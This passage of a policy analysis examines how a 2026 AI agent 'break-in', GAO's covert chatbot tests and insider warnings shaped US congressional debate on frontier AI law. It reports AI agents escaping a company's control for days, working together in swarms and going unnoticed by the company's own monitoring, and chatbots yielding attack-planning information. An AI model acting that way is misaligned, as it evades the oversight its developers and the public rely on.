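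Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator, asked GAO to test four popular chatbots covertly, and GAO reported that all of them eventually produced information that could help someone plan an attack. Hassan used the results to call for hearings and a law, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI replied that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier. Hassan probably suspected that the safeguards were weak, but unlike a senator who picks a finished study, she risked being embarrassed by a finding that they worked.

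### Warnings from inside, and the people who rejected them

In September, people inside the industry made much broader claims than the investigators had. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Kokotajlo later told the Senate that he saw about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028, which he described as a personal guess (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

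President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". He argued for leaving the industry alone, writing that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history and that China was doing nothing to hold AI back. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Trump took this as a reason for suspicion, although under the theory of biased advice, a warning that could ruin the people who give it is a reason to believe them.

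Hawley was suspicious of the executives too, but with better reason. He objected that they also wanted an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing the rules, both of which would benefit them. OpenAI had asked Congress that month for mandatory rules based on requirements it said it already met.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and that legislation could not be rushed. In remarks reported by the press, neither he nor Trump disputed METR's and Redwood's findings. The White House had taken the incident seriously in July, when Trump's technology adviser received a briefing on it. Johnson and Trump objected to the forecasts and to the burden of regulation, and investigating one break-in could not settle either dispute.

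Supporters of the strictest proposals rely on forecasts as well. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and in December he told the Senate that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say "we cannot control" the technology. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* quotes the speech. The incident shows that a company lost control of some agents for a few days, but the case for a permanent ban depends on the much larger claim that nobody will learn to control far more capable systems. Sanders had to cite expert opinion to support that claim.

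### Should a federal law override the states?

Safety research has been least useful in the debate over pre-emption. Cruz says that a federal standard must address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", while many Democrats want states to remain free to go further. Either side can cite the break-in. Supporters of pre-emption can say that the rules should be national because agents cross state borders instantly, and opponents can answer that California and New York passed laws while Congress passed none.

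The two main options for overriding state rules have very different effects. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within ten days (an invented figure). If the federal law overrode only weaker state rules, it would replace California's ordinary 15-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in force. If it overrode all state rules on the subject, New York would lose its faster reports. A company that wanted a single deadline could have one under either option, though under the first it would have to meet New York's everywhere.

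In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act to override only less strict state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. The most likely cause is the midterm elections on 3 November, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, so Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill through the House.

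Evidence may have had more influence on other changes to the bill. The new version would expand incident reporting, which Painter had requested, and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, which several witnesses had discussed. Cantwell's October framework had included reports on both subjects. This looks like elaborative use, though she may have wanted these clauses in July and left them out to keep Obernolte's support.

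### Did the break-in open a window?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that major laws become possible when people recognise a problem while a workable proposal is available and the politics are favourable. This "policy window" soon closes, so those who succeed usually have their proposals ready beforehand. Thomas Birkland developed one part of this theory in *After Disaster* (1997), which studied "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal a danger of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. After such an event, advocates of change can put forward research and proposals that few people had noticed.

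The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is one of Birkland's cases. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether federal law should override state law. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill and let states keep stricter rules. Seventeen months after the Hugging Face incident would be December 2027, so the lack of a federal AI law in early December 2026 is weak evidence against Birkland's theory. But the break-in injured nobody and left nothing to film, unlike the spill, which covered beaches and killed wildlife in front of television cameras.

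Legislators already had proposals when OpenAI made its disclosure. The sponsors of the Frontier Act must have started writing it earlier, because a bill that creates a new Commerce Department post and a system of licensed auditors takes longer than two days to write. Crowell & Moring date its introduction to June, but WLRN cites a congressional record from 23 July. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill dates from September 2025. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill they had introduced in 2023.

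Research was ready too, but members made much less visible use of it. In May, METR's Frontier Risk Report had warned about agents inside AI companies. In June, the director of the developers' association told Ogles's subcommittee that the latest models' hacking abilities matched forecasts from over a year earlier and "should not have come as a surprise". After July, members could have said that independent researchers had warned them, but in the statements that reporters and congressional offices published, they pointed to the break-in instead. The public record therefore fits the theory well for the bills but rather poorly for the earlier research, though staff may have read METR's report in private.

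A comparison of positions before and after OpenAI's disclosure gives a rough idea of who moved.

| Politician | Before 21 July 2026 | Afterwards | Moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell (D) | Co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards | Binding standards and continuous testing | Yes |
| Thune (R) | 2023 bill that let developers certify themselves | Talks on making developers legally responsible for reducing harm | Perhaps |
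| Hawley (R) | Bills in 2025 for federal testing and AI product liability | Liability for hacking by agents | Same remedies, new target |
| Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing | Federal testing | No |
| Warner (D) | Security agency tests before release | The same | No |
| Trump (R) | Voluntary early access for the government | Voluntary accord with developers | No |

Cantwell's position changed most clearly. She was already arguing against self-certification at a hearing the week after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. METR and Redwood reported a month after that hearing, and the insiders' warnings came six weeks after it, so only the incident itself came early enough to have caused the change. But she may not have changed her mind at all. Her earlier bill had a Republican sponsor, and voluntary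 standards may have been the most she could hope for from a Republican Senate. By October she had a good chance of chairing the committee.

The investigations also had a subtler effect, visible in members' language. In July, Cantwell spoke of "one of its advanced models" breaking out, and Lieu of "an advanced AI model" that had gone rogue. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter of 15 September in which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms". Between those dates, the public learned that hundreds of agents had worked together. A senator who pictures a swarm may ask different questions from one who pictures a single faulty program, and that would be conceptual use. The change can't be attributed to METR alone, because OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the July and September quotations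 come from different people.

The insiders' warnings seem to have created the most urgency. Solender counts several new bipartisan efforts in the week after employees went public, and says that the warnings "breathed new life" into existing proposals. Some of the momentum was older. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Congress is normally away in August, so a report published on 26 August would have had little visible effect until September whatever it contained. The three influences arrived within eight weeks of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

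The politics were unfavourable. Six days after Gold's article, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Johnson was sending the House home until after the election, and Trump opposed regulation. The bill expected in mid-September was still being negotiated on 7 October.

### Divisions between the parties and inside them

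Nearly every prominent bill has sponsors from both parties, which makes the issue look less partisan than it is. Sponsors recruit a partner from the other party, so one Republican sponsor on each of five bills is little evidence of what other Republicans think. The hearing is a less selective sample. Democrats there mostly wanted mandatory standards or reviews. Of the four Republicans reporters quoted, Hawley wanted new liability rules, Moody asked about reporting, and Ernst and Scott stayed close to the president's position. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party.

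Republicans are more deeply split than Democrats, because they disagree about whether to have binding rules at all, while Democrats disagree mainly about how far those rules should go, from Cantwell's testing to Sanders's ban. The two parties are also far apart from each other. No frontier AI safety bill had reached a floor vote by early December, so there is no roll call to test this against.

Voters may change Congress's position on AI more than any study does. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Michigan, Peters, who had worried about falling behind China, did not run again, and the senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, also enters the House in January with plans for federal safety standards and independent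 checks.

House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system goes wrong, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what happened, and to advise Congress. It might get answers much faster than an official inquiry. But in the German wiki case, the company's own monitoring missed the problem, which suggests the caucus should also ask outside researchers.

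On 4 December the Associated Press, in the article carried by WPXI, found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law and no agreement on pre-emption. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all Democrats voted together, they would need four Republican votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.
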